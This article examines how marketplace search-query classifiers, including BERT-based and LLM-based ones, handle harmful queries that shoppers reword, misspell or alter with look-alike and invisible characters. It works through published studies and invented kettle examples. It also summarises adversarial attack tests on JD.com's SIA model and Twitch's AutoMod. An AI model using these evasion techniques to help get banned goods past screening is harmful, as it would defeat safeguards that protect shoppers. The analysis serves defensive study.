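# How well marketplace search-query classifiers withstand reworded harmful queries

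## How marketplaces screen search queries

Online marketplaces such as Amazon, eBay and Facebook Marketplace ban some goods and restrict others, for instance to adults. A marketplace can enforce these rules by checking what sellers list and what shoppers type into the search box. It checks searches with a query classifier, a model that assigns each query a category, such as harmful, adult or ordinary. A sensitive query is one that the marketplace wants to block, restrict or answer differently. Some shoppers reword a sensitive query to get it past the classifier, which counts as evasion if the new query keeps the original meaning and still finds the product. Few published studies test evasion on marketplace queries, so much of the evidence comes from related research on product listings, social media posts and requests to chatbots.

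### From the search box to the results page

Marketplace software usually cleans up a query before searching for products. *OneQuery* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes how AliExpress, Alibaba's international shopping site, has done this in production. One model identifies the language. If the query is not in English, a second model corrects its spelling and a third translates it. A final model tags the words of the English version by meaning. Each model receives only the output of the one before it, so later models cannot repair an early mistake. For example, a Dutch shopper might type *ketel* (kettle) on a marketplace that bans kettles. If the spelling corrector changed this to *kegel* (cone), the translator would produce "cone", and no later model would receive the shopper's original word.

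A marketplace can run its query classifier before or after the spelling corrector. If the classifier runs first, it must recognise a misspelling of "kettle" without help. If it runs afterwards, the corrector will have fixed some misspellings, but any errors the corrector introduces will also reach the classifier.

Next the search engine retrieves listings, and it may also use a classifier for this. Facebook Marketplace uses *HierCat*, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built to sort hundreds of millions of queries a day into about six thousand product categories. The engine then ranks listings higher when their category matches the query's. HierCat is meant to make results more relevant, but it works in much the same way as a classifier that screens for harmful queries.

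Finally, the site shows results, a warning or nothing. Liao (2026) searched one shopping site for *记者调查擦边手办灰产*, an investigation of suggestive figurines in the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*. A sexual search term brought up explicit models in normal mode, but in the mode for minors it brought up a notice that the site withholds items unsuitable for children. Searches in the minors' mode still turned up other revealing figurines, and the search bar kept suggesting similar goods based on what the account had viewed before.

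### Why a site checks listings as well as queries

Listings are in most ways easier to check than search queries. A listing has a title, a description and photographs, and one decision to block it protects every shopper. The average search query is about three words long, according to *Hierarchical Query Classification in E-commerce Search* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes Amazon's classifier for sensitive queries. According to eBay's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for 2024, filed under European Union law, algorithms usually evaluate an item while the seller is creating the listing, then either block it or pass it to a human investigator.

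The weakness of screening listings is that sellers choose what goes in them. When the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asked about airbags, eBay answered that it reviews listings by machine and by hand, using the information sellers provide. Sellers can leave out information, as those in Liao's investigation did when they put only a cartoon character's name in the title and blurred the revealing parts of the photographs. Other sellers mislead by accident. An older Consumer Reports article found many recalled baby products on second-hand sites under generic descriptions, with no model name for a filter to match.

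A query check covers some of what the listing check misses. If a seller lists a kettle as "kitchen appliance, see photos", the listing check may pass it, but the query filter still checks the search when a shopper types "kettle". The query check can also factor in who is searching, as the minors' mode does, and why. Amazon's categories for harmful queries include self-harm, where the goods may be lawful to sell and the concern is the shopper's state of mind.

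The listing check still accounts for most of the screening, at least by volume. In its *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026), eBay reports that it blocked 98.2% of prohibited listings at creation. It counts 244.5 million blocked potential violations of its rules on prohibited and restricted items, against 2.5 billion live listings. The true percentage may be lower, because eBay can only count the prohibited listings it found. If the 98.2% refers to those 244.5 million blocks, the remaining 1.8% is about 4.5 million listings that went live.

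### Word lists and learned classifiers

The simplest query filter is a word list, which blocks any query containing a listed word. In our example, a list containing "kettle" would catch "electric kettle", miss "ketle", and wrongly block "kettle descaler", which is legal in our example. *Design and Development of a Localized E-Commerce Solution for Students* (2024), which describes a small student marketplace called ShareSpace, criticizes keyword blacklists for misjudging many listings and so creating work for human reviewers. ShareSpace uses Google's Gemini model to judge listings instead, but it still checks them against a word list first, because settling the obvious cases this way saves time and calls to the model.

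A machine-learned classifier learns a rule from labelled examples. Labelling by hand is expensive, so companies often infer labels from shoppers' behaviour. *Shareable Representations for Search Query Understanding* (2020), a paper by Amazon researchers, labelled a query "adult" if it had led to a certain number of interactions with products already classed as adult. Its dataset had 2.9 million queries, half adult and half not. The kettle marketplace could do the same with queries that used to lead to clicks on kettles. An advantage of this method is that the labels don't depend on a query's wording. If shoppers typed "tea machine" and clicked on kettles, that query would be labelled as a search for kettles.

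Many current classifiers are transformers, the neural network design behind Google's BERT and today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("kettle" might be one token and "ketle" two or three), and interprets each token using the others, so it can treat "kettle" differently in "kettle descaler" and "electric kettle". The model then represents the whole query as a list of numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings get similar embeddings. HierCat's embeddings have 128 numbers, and it compares a query's embedding with each category's to find the closest match. Value Added Resource's *Etsy Releases Transparency Report For 2024* quotes a statement from Etsy that it was adding detection by large language models to the machine learning it had long used to police its marketplace.

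The classifier gives each query a score, and the site chooses a threshold above which it acts. Suppose "electric kettle" scores 0.97 and the threshold is 0.80. A shopper could get past the classifier with a query that scores 0.79, even if it doesn't look innocent.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more sensitive queries but also blocks more ordinary ones. Recall is the share of sensitive queries that the classifier catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary queries that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged queries that are sensitive, and it depends heavily on how rare sensitive queries are.

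They are very rare. He, Wang and colleagues put them at under 0.05% to 0.15% of Amazon's queries. So let the kettle marketplace receive a million queries, of which 1,000 ask for kettles. A classifier with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If its false alarm rate is 1%, which sounds respectable, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary queries. Precision is then 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%: eleven of every twelve blocked shoppers wanted something else. In general, where *s* is the share of queries that are sensitive, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate,

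precision = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

The same classifier would be more precise where sensitive queries are more common. In *CYCLOSA* (2018), a study of privacy in web search, crowd workers labelled 10,000 queries and judged 15.74% of them sensitive, under a broad definition that included health, politics and religion. At that share, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would have 94% precision. For nine out of ten flags to be correct at the same recall, a marketplace would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, or one ordinary query in ten thousand. This encourages a marketplace to set a high threshold for flagging queries, which makes harmful ones more likely to be missed.

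Researchers use adversarial examples to test what happens when people actively try to get past a classifier, which none of these measures describes. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately changed so that a model misjudges them while people still understand them. The attack success rate is the share of these examples that the model gets wrong, but studies define it differently, and the difference can be large. Suppose the classifier already misses 10 of 100 plain kettle queries, and after rewording it misses those 10 and 36 more. The attack success rate is 46% if all 100 queries are counted, but 40% if only the 90 that the classifier used to catch are counted.

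### What a reworded query has to achieve

A reworded query evades screening successfully if the classifier fails to flag it, it keeps its original meaning, and the search still returns the product. The table applies these three conditions to four invented queries. It assumes that the classifier receives the raw text and that the search engine matches a few synonyms.

| Query | Does the classifier miss it? | Does it still mean a kettle? | Does the search find kettles? |
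|---|---|---|---|
| electric kettle | No | Yes | Yes |
| kitchen things | Yes | No | Hardly: mostly toasters and pans |
| k-e-7-7-l-e | Yes | Yes | No: an empty page |
| hot water jug | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a marketplace bans kettles and a shopper rewords a search for one as "hot water jug", "kitchen things" or "k-e-7-7-l-e". Only the first is likely to help the shopper find a kettle. "Kitchen things" gets through because it no longer asks for anything banned, and "k-e-7-7-l-e" would fool the classifier and be clear to a person, but it matches no listing. An attack success rate counts these last two as classifier failures unless the study also checks the query's meaning and its search results. A chatbot can answer a garbled request directly, but a garbled search query is useful only if the search engine can match it to a listing.

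Search engines are getting better at matching reworded queries to products, which helps honest customers. *RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems* (2025) explains that traditional systems struggle to retrieve the right products when queries are misspelled or too general. Shopping sites therefore add a step that rewrites these queries, and they also add synonyms. *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of eBay, which mines synonyms from its search logs because shoppers use everyday words and catalogues use formal ones. These changes make a search for "hot water jug" more likely to return a kettle. A reworded harmful query can therefore evade screening if the search engine still matches it to the product but the classifier doesn't flag it.

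A marketplace could reduce the problem of misspellings by correcting queries before classifying them, but how much this helps depends on how often the corrector acts. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) reports that its best fast system changed only 72% of misspelled queries. SymSpell, a simpler corrector, changed 84%, but it got just 22% exactly right and left only 65% of correctly spelled queries unchanged. Shopping queries may differ from Japanese music searches, and a large language model in the same test attempted to correct 99% of misspelled queries. Still, there is a good reason to design correctors to act cautiously. In *GUIDE*, which describes a corrector for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that when a site recommends queries to its users, false corrections often do more harm than missed typos. A corrector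 designed with that priority will pass some odd spellings on to the classifier unchanged.

### Slips and deliberate rewording

Most unusual spellings are accidental. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish these from intentional misspellings, which people may write for emphasis, to mark a group identity, or to get past moderation tools and spam filters. They also distinguish spelling correction, which mainly fixes typing errors, from normalisation, which converts any unusual form, including slang, to a standard one.

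A classifier can't tell an accidental misspelling from a deliberate one by looking at a single query. Someone typing in a hurry and someone evading a ban may both enter "ketle", and the marketplace wants to treat both queries the same way. The difference shows up across many queries. Typos follow the keyboard layout and the sound of the word, so past logs are a fair guide to future typos. In Chinese, Yang and colleagues note, most typos are sound-alike characters that come from typing by pronunciation. Some sound-alikes, however, are deliberate puns. People who reword queries on purpose reuse whatever got through last time, including wordings that no one would type by accident, such as the coded terms that some groups use for prohibited goods.

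Handling typos well doesn't show that a classifier can withstand deliberate evasion. To make Amazon's classifier more robust, He, Wang and colleagues trained it partly on unlabelled queries that resembled labelled ones, many of them typos. They describe queries purposefully written to bypass the classifier as a limitation and leave the problem to future work.

### Banned goods that a plain search finds

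Buyers can sometimes find banned products without trying to evade a marketplace's screening. In September 2026 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published an evaluation of four second-hand marketplaces: Craigslist, eBay, Facebook Marketplace and Mercari. According to Consumer Reports' accompanying petition, *Facebook Marketplace* (2026), evaluators searched each site for four types of baby product that US law effectively bans, including drop-side cribs and in-bed sleepers, and found banned products on every one.

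Consumer Reports counted listings for in-bed sleepers in *Banned, Unsafe Baby Products Still for Sale on Popular Secondhand Marketplaces*. On Facebook Marketplace, evaluators stopped counting after 65 listings, 50 of which were in-bed sleepers. They found 12 in 400 listings on Mercari, 7 in 400 on eBay and 2 in 49 on Craigslist. Consumer Reports rated the sites' controls on listings but did not test query filters, so its figures can't show whether any of the sites screened these searches. They do show that a query filter is one of several safeguards. Even a filter that withstands rewording can make no difference if it hasn't been set up to recognize a product as banned and the listing check has let the product through.

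All four sites got the lowest rating for catching unsafe or banned products before a listing goes live. This rating and eBay's 98.2% measure different things. eBay's figure is the share of prohibited listings it knows of that were blocked, while the evaluators looked at what shoppers could still find. The evaluators also drafted a listing for a generator that resembled a recalled model. No site asked for the model number or stopped the listing from going live.

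User reports, another layer of screening, worked little better. Facebook Marketplace, Craigslist and Mercari removed none of the banned products that the evaluators reported. eBay removed a padded crib bumper within 30 minutes but left an in-bed sleeper up. After seeing the findings, eBay and Facebook Marketplace updated their lists of prohibited items. Facebook Marketplace also told Consumer Reports that it had reviewed its automated warnings for categories including car seats and generators, but the evaluators could not trigger a warning when they tried again.

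## How a semantic classifier scores a query

A semantic classifier scores a query by estimating its meaning instead of checking it against a list of words. This should help against rewording, since "hot water jug" and "kettle" mean nearly the same thing. But the classifier's estimates are based on past queries, and a shopper can look for wordings that it estimates poorly. He et al. give the formulas, training data and test results for Amazon's sensitive-query classifier, so a reader can trace a query through it and see where a new wording would lower the score.

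The classifier sorts queries into parent categories and, within them, child categories. For example, "harmful" divides into self-harm and harm to others. The imaginary marketplace that bans kettles could have a parent category "kettles", with the children "electric kettles" and "stovetop kettles", and a separate category for ordinary goods.

### From words to a score

BERT turns the query into an embedding, *e*. A plain classifier would score *e* directly, but Amazon's also uses BERT embeddings of the category names, such as "adult products". It links each parent category to its children in a graph, and a small two-layer neural network mixes each category's embedding with those of its neighbours twice, once per layer. The embedding for "electric kettles" therefore includes some information from "kettles" and, through it, from "stovetop kettles". The result is a table of category embeddings,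 *G*, with one row per category.

Next comes a step called attention, which works out how relevant each category is to the query:

*A* = softmax((*e* · *W*) · *G*ᵀ)

The matrix *W* converts the query embedding to the same length as the category embeddings. Multiplying by *G*ᵀ then gives one number per category, higher where the query and the category are more alike, and softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to one. The classifier uses the weights to average the category embeddings, joins the average to the query's own embedding, and scores the two together:

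*l* = *A* × *G*

*ŷ* = *f*([*e*, *l*])

Here *f* is the final scoring function and *ŷ* holds the predicted scores.

As an invented example of how rewording affects this stage, suppose the query "electric kettle" scores 3 for "electric kettles", 1 for "stovetop kettles" and 0 for "ordinary goods". Softmax turns these scores into weights of 84%, 11% and 4%, so nearly all the added information points to kettles. If the reworded query "hot water jug" scores 1.5, 0.5 and 2, the weights become 33%, 12% and 55%, and most of the added information points to ordinary goods. Category names are useful because a three-word query contains so little information, but they help least when the query avoids the category's vocabulary.

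### What training rewards

Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Amazon's classifier has two. With a minus sign that the paper leaves out, the first is

classification loss = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *ŷ*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *ŷ*ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ log *ŷ*ⱼ]

where *y*ᵢ is the correct label of query *i* and *ŷ*ᵢ the predicted score. The first two terms are standard: the loss falls as the right category scores higher and the wrong ones lower. In the last term, *j* runs over the child categories that share a parent with the right one, and λ, which Amazon's researchers set to 1, controls how much they count. This term raises the scores of sibling categories. If the model misreads "stovetop kettle", it is then more likely to choose "electric kettles" than "ordinary goods", and a marketplace that blocks both kinds of kettle loses nothing by the mistake. Without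 the minus sign, training would lower the score of the correct category.

The second loss is contrastive. It trains the model to bring the embeddings of positive pairs of queries together and move those of negative pairs apart. Amazon applies it at two levels. Within a parent category, "electric kettle" and "cordless kettle" form a positive pair, and "electric kettle" and "stovetop kettle" form a negative pair. Between parent categories, "electric kettle" and "stovetop kettle" become the positive pair, and "electric kettle" and "garden hose" the negative one. The result should be nested groups, with electric kettles closest to each other, stovetop kettles a little farther away and garden hoses much farther away.

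The formula that He and colleagues print would produce the opposite. Let *q* be a query, *p* its positive partner and *n* its negative one, and let sim be cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The printed version is

within-parent loss = −log(exp(sim(*q*, *n*)) / Σ exp(sim(*q*, *p*)))

With one pair of each kind, this simplifies to sim(*q*, *p*) − sim(*q*, *n*). If the model correctly gives the positive pair a similarity of 0.9 and the negative pair 0.2, the loss is 0.7. If it swaps the two scores, the loss falls to −0.7. Because training minimizes the loss, it would push matching queries apart. The between-parent formula has the same fault, and both faulty formulas appear in the copy of He and colleagues' paper on Amazon's website.

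The usual form comes from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), and *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes it out in full. For a single positive pair it is

loss = −log(exp(sim(*q*, *p*)) / Σₓ exp(sim(*q*, *x*)))

where *x* runs over all the queries that the model compares with *q*, positive and negative alike. In the same example the good arrangement now gives a loss of 0.40 and the bad one 1.10. The Amazon paper describes positive and negative pairs in the ordinary way, so this is almost certainly what its authors meant. The usual form also concentrates training on hard cases. Pairs that the model still confuses change it much more than pairs it already handles well, so "kettle" and "kettle descaler" would teach it more than "kettle" and "garden hose".

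Two weights, *a* and *b*, combine the losses:

contrastive loss = *a* × within-parent loss + (1 − *a*) × between-parent loss

total loss = *b* × contrastive loss + (1 − *b*) × classification loss

All of this depends on labelled queries. Training moves "hot water jug" towards the kettles only if someone has labelled it, or a very similar query, as a search for kettles. Otherwise the query stays where BERT's pretraining on general English text placed it, which may well be among the jugs.

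### Learning from unlabelled queries

Labelled examples are scarce, so Amazon's researchers also use self-training. The classifier predicts categories for unlabelled queries, and the researchers add some of its confident predictions to the training data as if they were true labels. They then retrain the classifier and repeat until it stops improving.

The obvious danger is that wrong guesses become training data. To avoid this, the method compares each unlabelled query with the labelled queries nearest to it. "Nearest" can mean a small edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another ("ketle" is one change from "kettle"), or it can mean a similar embedding. The method then computes *D*, a measure of disagreement. *D* is larger if the neighbours' labels differ from the predicted category, and larger again if the neighbours differ among themselves.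 Both parts use KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The calculation runs once for child categories and once for parents, and a weight *c* combines the two results:

*D* = *c* × *D*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *D*₂

Suppose the classifier puts "ketle" under electric kettles, and all its labelled neighbours are in that category too. *D* is then about zero, and "ketle" looks like an excellent addition to the training data. But the paper makes the probability of selecting a query proportional to *D*, so "ketle" would almost never be selected, and the queries with the most doubtful labels would be the most likely to be selected.

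This must be another slip, because He and colleagues themselves argue that a prediction is probably right when it matches the labels nearby. *Neighborhood-Regularized Self-Training for Learning with Few Labels* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same measure in the sensible direction. It averages *D* over training rounds and makes a candidate's probability of selection proportional to *W* − *D*, where *W* is the largest value of *D* among the candidates. In tests on text and graph data, this selection reduced errors in the guessed labels by 36.8% compared with the best rival method.

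Amazon's researchers expect self-training to help with mistyped queries, which is plausible because a typo is usually close to the correct spelling. Self-training selects queries on which the classifier is confident and the neighbours agree. In this important respect it is the opposite of adversarial training, which the researchers suggest it resembles, because adversarial training teaches a model with inputs made to fool it.

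Suppose the classifier confidently labels the harmful query "hot water jug" as ordinary, and the query's nearest labelled neighbours are "glass water jug" and "hot water bottle". Then *D* is close to zero, and the query may enter the training data as ordinary, which would make the next version of the classifier even more confident in the mistake. Xu and colleagues describe this general problem as confirmation bias. Choosing queries by their neighbours protects against isolated errors, but not against a harmful wording whose nearest neighbours are ordinary queries.

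### What Amazon measured

He et al. sampled 9 to 10 million Amazon queries. Between 40% and 50% had no label, and 45% to 58% were labeled "non-sensitive". Queries about adult products made up 3% to 6%, adult content 0.3% to 0.5%, harm to others 0.01% to 0.03%, and self-harm 0.003% to 0.005%. Sensitive queries make up a far larger share of the sample than of Amazon's traffic, where they account for at most about 0.15%.

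The researchers compared models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Micro-F1 pools all queries, so the large categories dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the categories' F1 scores, so self-harm counts as much as ordinary goods. The paper reports Amazon's results only as differences in points. The table puts them on one scale, where BERT fine-tuned on the same data scores zero. HiTIN, the strongest competing method, also uses the category hierarchy.

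| Classifier | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0 | 0 |
| HiTIN | +2.91 | +3.35 |
| Amazon's full classifier | +3.26 | +4.10 |
| … without contrastive learning | +1.70 | +3.06 |
| … without self-training | +2.20 | +2.16 |
| … without the label hierarchy | −1.66 | −2.15 |

The full classifier clearly beats plain BERT and narrowly beats HiTIN. Most of its advantage depends on the label hierarchy. Without the hierarchy, the system does worse than BERT alone. Self-training adds almost two points of Macro-F1, which suggests that it helps most with rare categories. The gain might be larger against a model without self-training, because every competing method, including BERT, used a simpler version of it.

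These results also suggest that the working code doesn't contain the misprints. If the contrastive loss pushed matching queries apart, removing it should have improved the results, but it made them worse. Raising the loss's weight *b* from 0.01 to 0.1 added 2.25 points of Macro-F1. At 0.9, Macro-F1 fell by 6.49 points, presumably because the model was learning to arrange queries more than to classify them.

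The Macro-F1 figures may be imprecise, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The whole sample contains roughly 270 to 500 self-harm queries. The researchers kept 10% of the data for testing, which would leave 27 to 50 self-harm queries, so a handful of them could move that category's score by several points.

Amazon put the classifier into its search module, where it replaced a rule-based system. Human labellers checked samples of flagged queries before and after the change and found that precision had improved, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Because they checked only flagged queries, they couldn't measure how many sensitive ones the classifier missed. The other tests don't separate misspelled queries from correctly spelled ones, and they don't include deliberately evasive queries, which the paper names as a limitation. The classifier's four-point gain over BERT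 is evidence that it classifies Amazon's usual queries better, but it is little evidence of how well it would catch queries written to evade it.

### The price of a lower threshold

If reworded queries get low scores, the marketplace can catch more of them by lowering its threshold, but this also raises the false alarm rate. On the kettle marketplace, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate already had a precision of only about 8%.

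Test results can hide this problem, so a classifier that is unusable on real traffic may look usable in testing. In a sample like Amazon's, where at least 3% of queries are sensitive, the classifier with the 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of about 74%.

Recall also depends on the mix of queries. If *w* is the share of sensitive queries that shoppers have reworded, *r*₁ the recall on plain queries and *r*₂ the recall on reworded ones, then

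overall recall = (1 − *w*) × *r*₁ + *w* × *r*₂

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of plain kettle queries and 45% of reworded ones. If one kettle query in ten is reworded, overall recall is 90%, even though the classifier misses more than half of the reworded queries. If more people learn to reword their queries and the share rises to half, recall drops to 70% with no change to the classifier. Measured recall may not show the drop, because a test set contains only the sensitive queries that someone recognised and labelled.

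The next table uses invented figures to show what happens as the threshold falls. The figures are based on an assumed ten million queries, 9,000 plain requests for kettles and 1,000 reworded ones.

| Threshold | Recall, plain | Recall, reworded | False alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 45% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |
| Medium | 97% | 60% | 0.1% | 9,330 | 9,990 | 48% |
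| Low | 99% | 75% | 1% | 9,660 | 99,900 | 9% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 660 more kettle queries, 300 of them reworded. It also blocks 98,901 more ordinary shoppers, or about 330 for every additional reworded query. The exact ratio depends on the invented figures, but it is likely to be high because a successful rewording gets a low score by looking like an ordinary query. Any threshold low enough to catch "hot water jug" will probably also block many people who want a jug.

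A better classifier would raise the score of "hot water jug" without changing the score of "glass water jug". That requires new information about the wording, from labels, a better language model or a source outside the query.

### Classifiers at NAVER and Bing

A false alarm rate that is too high for a marketplace can be tolerable elsewhere. *Taxonomy and Analysis of Sensitive User Queries in Generative AI Search System* (Jo, Park et al., 2024) describes the query classifier for an AI search service at NAVER, which runs South Korea's leading search portal. The service writes an answer to each query, and if the classifier flags the query, the service answers more carefully or declines.

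The classifier adds one layer to HyperCLOVA X, NAVER's large language model, and the researchers trained only that layer. They trained it on 6,761 examples, far fewer than Amazon's millions, to sort queries into twelve sensitive categories and a safe one. On a test set of 300 queries, the classifier was right 87% of the time. It recognised 157 of the 175 safe queries as safe, a false alarm rate of about 10%.

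NAVER's classifier did much better on real traffic. It flagged 3% to 4% of daily queries as sensitive. Labellers checked about 50 flagged queries a day and judged 74.7% of the flags correct, excluding cases they couldn't decide, or 60% if those cases count as errors. So wrong flags came to around 1% of all queries. In the kettle marketplace, the same false alarm rate gave a precision of 8%. NAVER's precision is far higher because its users type sensitive queries far more often. This is partly because NAVER counts discriminatory questions and requests to predict share prices as sensitive.

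Jo and colleagues also keep hand-written rules that override the classifier. A whitelist lets through harmless queries that the classifier wrongly flags, and a blacklist stops sensitive ones that it misses. The rules take effect without retraining, and later versions of the classifier learn from them. Precision rose from 67.4% at launch to 75.2% after the team added rules and updated the model.

With such rules, marketplace staff can quickly block a wording they already know about. They could blacklist "hot water jug" on the day they noticed it. Noticing it is harder, because a daily sample of flagged queries can reveal false alarms but not the harmful queries that the classifier missed. NAVER lets users report mistakes, but a shopper who has just got past a filter is unlikely to report it.

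In *Building Effective Query Classifiers*, KhudaBukhsh, Bennett and White (2015) studied an even rarer kind of query, searches on Microsoft's Bing that showed an intention to self-harm. They wanted to recognise these searches so that a search engine could respond with help. A random sample of 600 queries contained one, from which they estimated a rate of about one in 100 million. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single query. They found 128 when they sampled 600 queries from search sessions that also included a query already on their list. People with a particular aim tend to make several related searches in one sitting, so sessions are a promising place to look for unfamiliar wordings.

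Their classifier was a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model, that used sequences of one, two and three words. Trained only on queries gathered from Bing's search suggestions, it had a recall of 28.94%. Adding the related queries doubled recall to 57.89% and raised precision from 68.75% to 73.33%. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing 38 self-harm queries, of which the first version caught 11 and the second 22. Some of the queries it still missed contained typos that a spelling corrector could have fixed.

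KhudaBukhsh and colleagues also weighted their results by how often people typed each query, which raised recall to 83.31%. Common queries are easier to classify, and they make up much of the traffic. A shopper who invents a new wording types a rare query, so the unweighted 58% probably better reflects how such a classifier handles evasion. Even 58% may be too high, since the people in Bing's logs had little reason to disguise what they were looking for.

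### Large language models that read the policy

Marketplaces have begun to use much larger models in search, some of which have safety training. In *SIA*, Zhai, Chen and Zhang (2026) describe one that the Chinese retailer JD.com built from Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It suggests and corrects queries, writes product titles, and reviews content for risks. They tested its safety with requests designed to trick it and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that produced the intended harmful behaviour. The average rate fell from 16.68% for the original model to 13.65% for JD.com's, and the rate for prohibited goods fell from 10.85% to 7.81%.

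That improvement is modest and concerns a different task. The test consists of requests for a chatbot's help, such as explaining how to describe a prohibited item as a common product, and the chatbot fails if it helps. A three-word search contains no such request and gives a model much less information to judge.

A large language model can, however, apply a new rule without retraining. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model that screens chatbot requests and accepts new category definitions while it is running. In one example, the researchers gave it a long definition of prohibited merchandise and a request for marketing points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The model placed the request in the new category with a confidence of 0.67 and generated the explanation that selling traps for wild animals could break wildlife laws. The kettle marketplace could try the same with a definition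 such as "any vessel sold for boiling water", which covers "hot water jug" without listing it.

As the mousetrap example also shows, a site with a broad definition must still choose a threshold. At 0.80 the request passes, and at 0.60 the site turns away someone who may only be selling mousetraps. Speed is another obstacle. Zhai and colleagues note that search systems have to respond within milliseconds, so companies can usually deploy only small models, which are distilled from larger ones and reason less well than they do.

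## Misspellings, symbols and look-alike characters

A shopper can get a query past a classifier by altering characters instead of replacing words. A one-character change may be enough, because a model that recognises "kettle" may not recognise "ketle", which a person can read easily. Researchers have measured the effect of such changes mainly on social media posts, chat messages and web searches. None of the studies in this section tested a marketplace's query classifier, so their figures are only a rough guide to shopping sites.

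### How a changed letter lowers the score

A transformer's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser, the program that splits up the text, finds the longest entry that matches the start of a word, splits it off, and repeats this with the rest. A common word is usually a single entry. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) give the example of "information", which is one token. The misspelling "infromation" becomes four: "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion".

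Suppose the vocabulary includes "kettle" but not "ketle", so the misspelling becomes "ket" and "le". The classifier was trained on thousands of banned searches containing "kettle", but "ket" and "le" are weak evidence of a banned search because they occur in many unrelated words.

A simplified classifier shows what this does to the score. It starts from −1, adds a number for each token, and turns the total *t* into a score between 0 and 1:

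score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Suppose a classifier starts at −1, then adds 0.5 for "electric" and 4 for "kettle". The total for "electric kettle" is 3.5, which a logistic function converts to a score of 0.97. If the query is misspelled as "electric ketle", the classifier splits "ketle" into "ket", which adds 0.8, and "le", which adds 0.1. The total falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, the site blocks the first query and allows the second.

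In a real transformer, the fragments change the representation of "electric" instead of simply being added to it, so the embedding of the whole query moves. Zhuang and Zuccon added one random typo to each of 6,975 web searches. Every typo changed at least one token, and about 77% changed two or three. The more tokens a typo changed, the worse a BERT-based search engine did at finding the right passage.

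A typo's effect also depends on which word it is in, as *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) found for search. In the kettle example, a typo in "electric" would lower the score only to about 0.95.

The model could learn what "ketle" means if it saw the misspelling often enough, but Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* that misspellings are rare in training data. BERT-style models learn from edited text such as Wikipedia and books, and the standard collections of training queries also contain few misspellings.

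### Why short queries suffer more

The web searches in Zhuang and Zuccon's test had about seven tokens each, so a typo that changed two or three of them altered 29% to 43% of the query. Marketplace queries are often shorter. If a typo splits one word of a three-word, three-token query into three pieces, three of the five resulting tokens are fragments.

A product listing gives the classifier more text to work with than a short query does. Suppose a seller also writes "ketle", but the description mentions boiling water and a limescale filter, which together add 4 to the total. The listing still scores 0.99. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, suggest a similar reason for some of their results on search, namely that changing one token does more harm to a short keyword query than to a long, partly repetitive one.

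Length seems to help only when most of the text is unaltered. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible character after every character of a set of school maths problems. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 95.6% of the original problems and 57.5% of the altered ones. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem and altered that too, the model solved 22.3%. The introduction did not lower the score when the text was unaltered.

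### Typing errors and inserted symbols

Random typing errors reduce the performance of some recent moderation models fairly little. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small multilingual moderation model tested on Singlish, the English of Singapore. When its developers randomly changed capitals, punctuation and spelling in the test posts, the model's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 85.6. The score of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 64.0 to 52.2 on the same posts.

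People trying to evade a filter choose deliberately which characters to change. In 2017, *HotFlip* showed how to use a model's gradients to find the character change that increases its error most. Gradients measure how the error responds to small changes in the input. A shopper has no access to them, but in a three-word query it is usually obvious which word triggers the classifier.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate changes to offensive text on AutoMod, a filter that screens live chat on the video platform Twitch. They had GPT-4o alter each of 50 offensive fragments in six ways, such as adding spaces or punctuation or changing the spelling. AutoMod caught all the original fragments, but only 4% for some kinds of alteration.

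However, AutoMod recognised certain very common slurs in every altered form except spelled backwards. Twitch may have collected variants of the words it most expected people to disguise, and a marketplace could do the same for its main banned products. But the list of banned goods is long, and a marketplace would probably miss variants of the rarer ones.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some alterations are impossible to see. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same on most screens, but a computer stores them as different characters. Other characters take up no space on the screen. A tokeniser treats a word altered in either way as unfamiliar.

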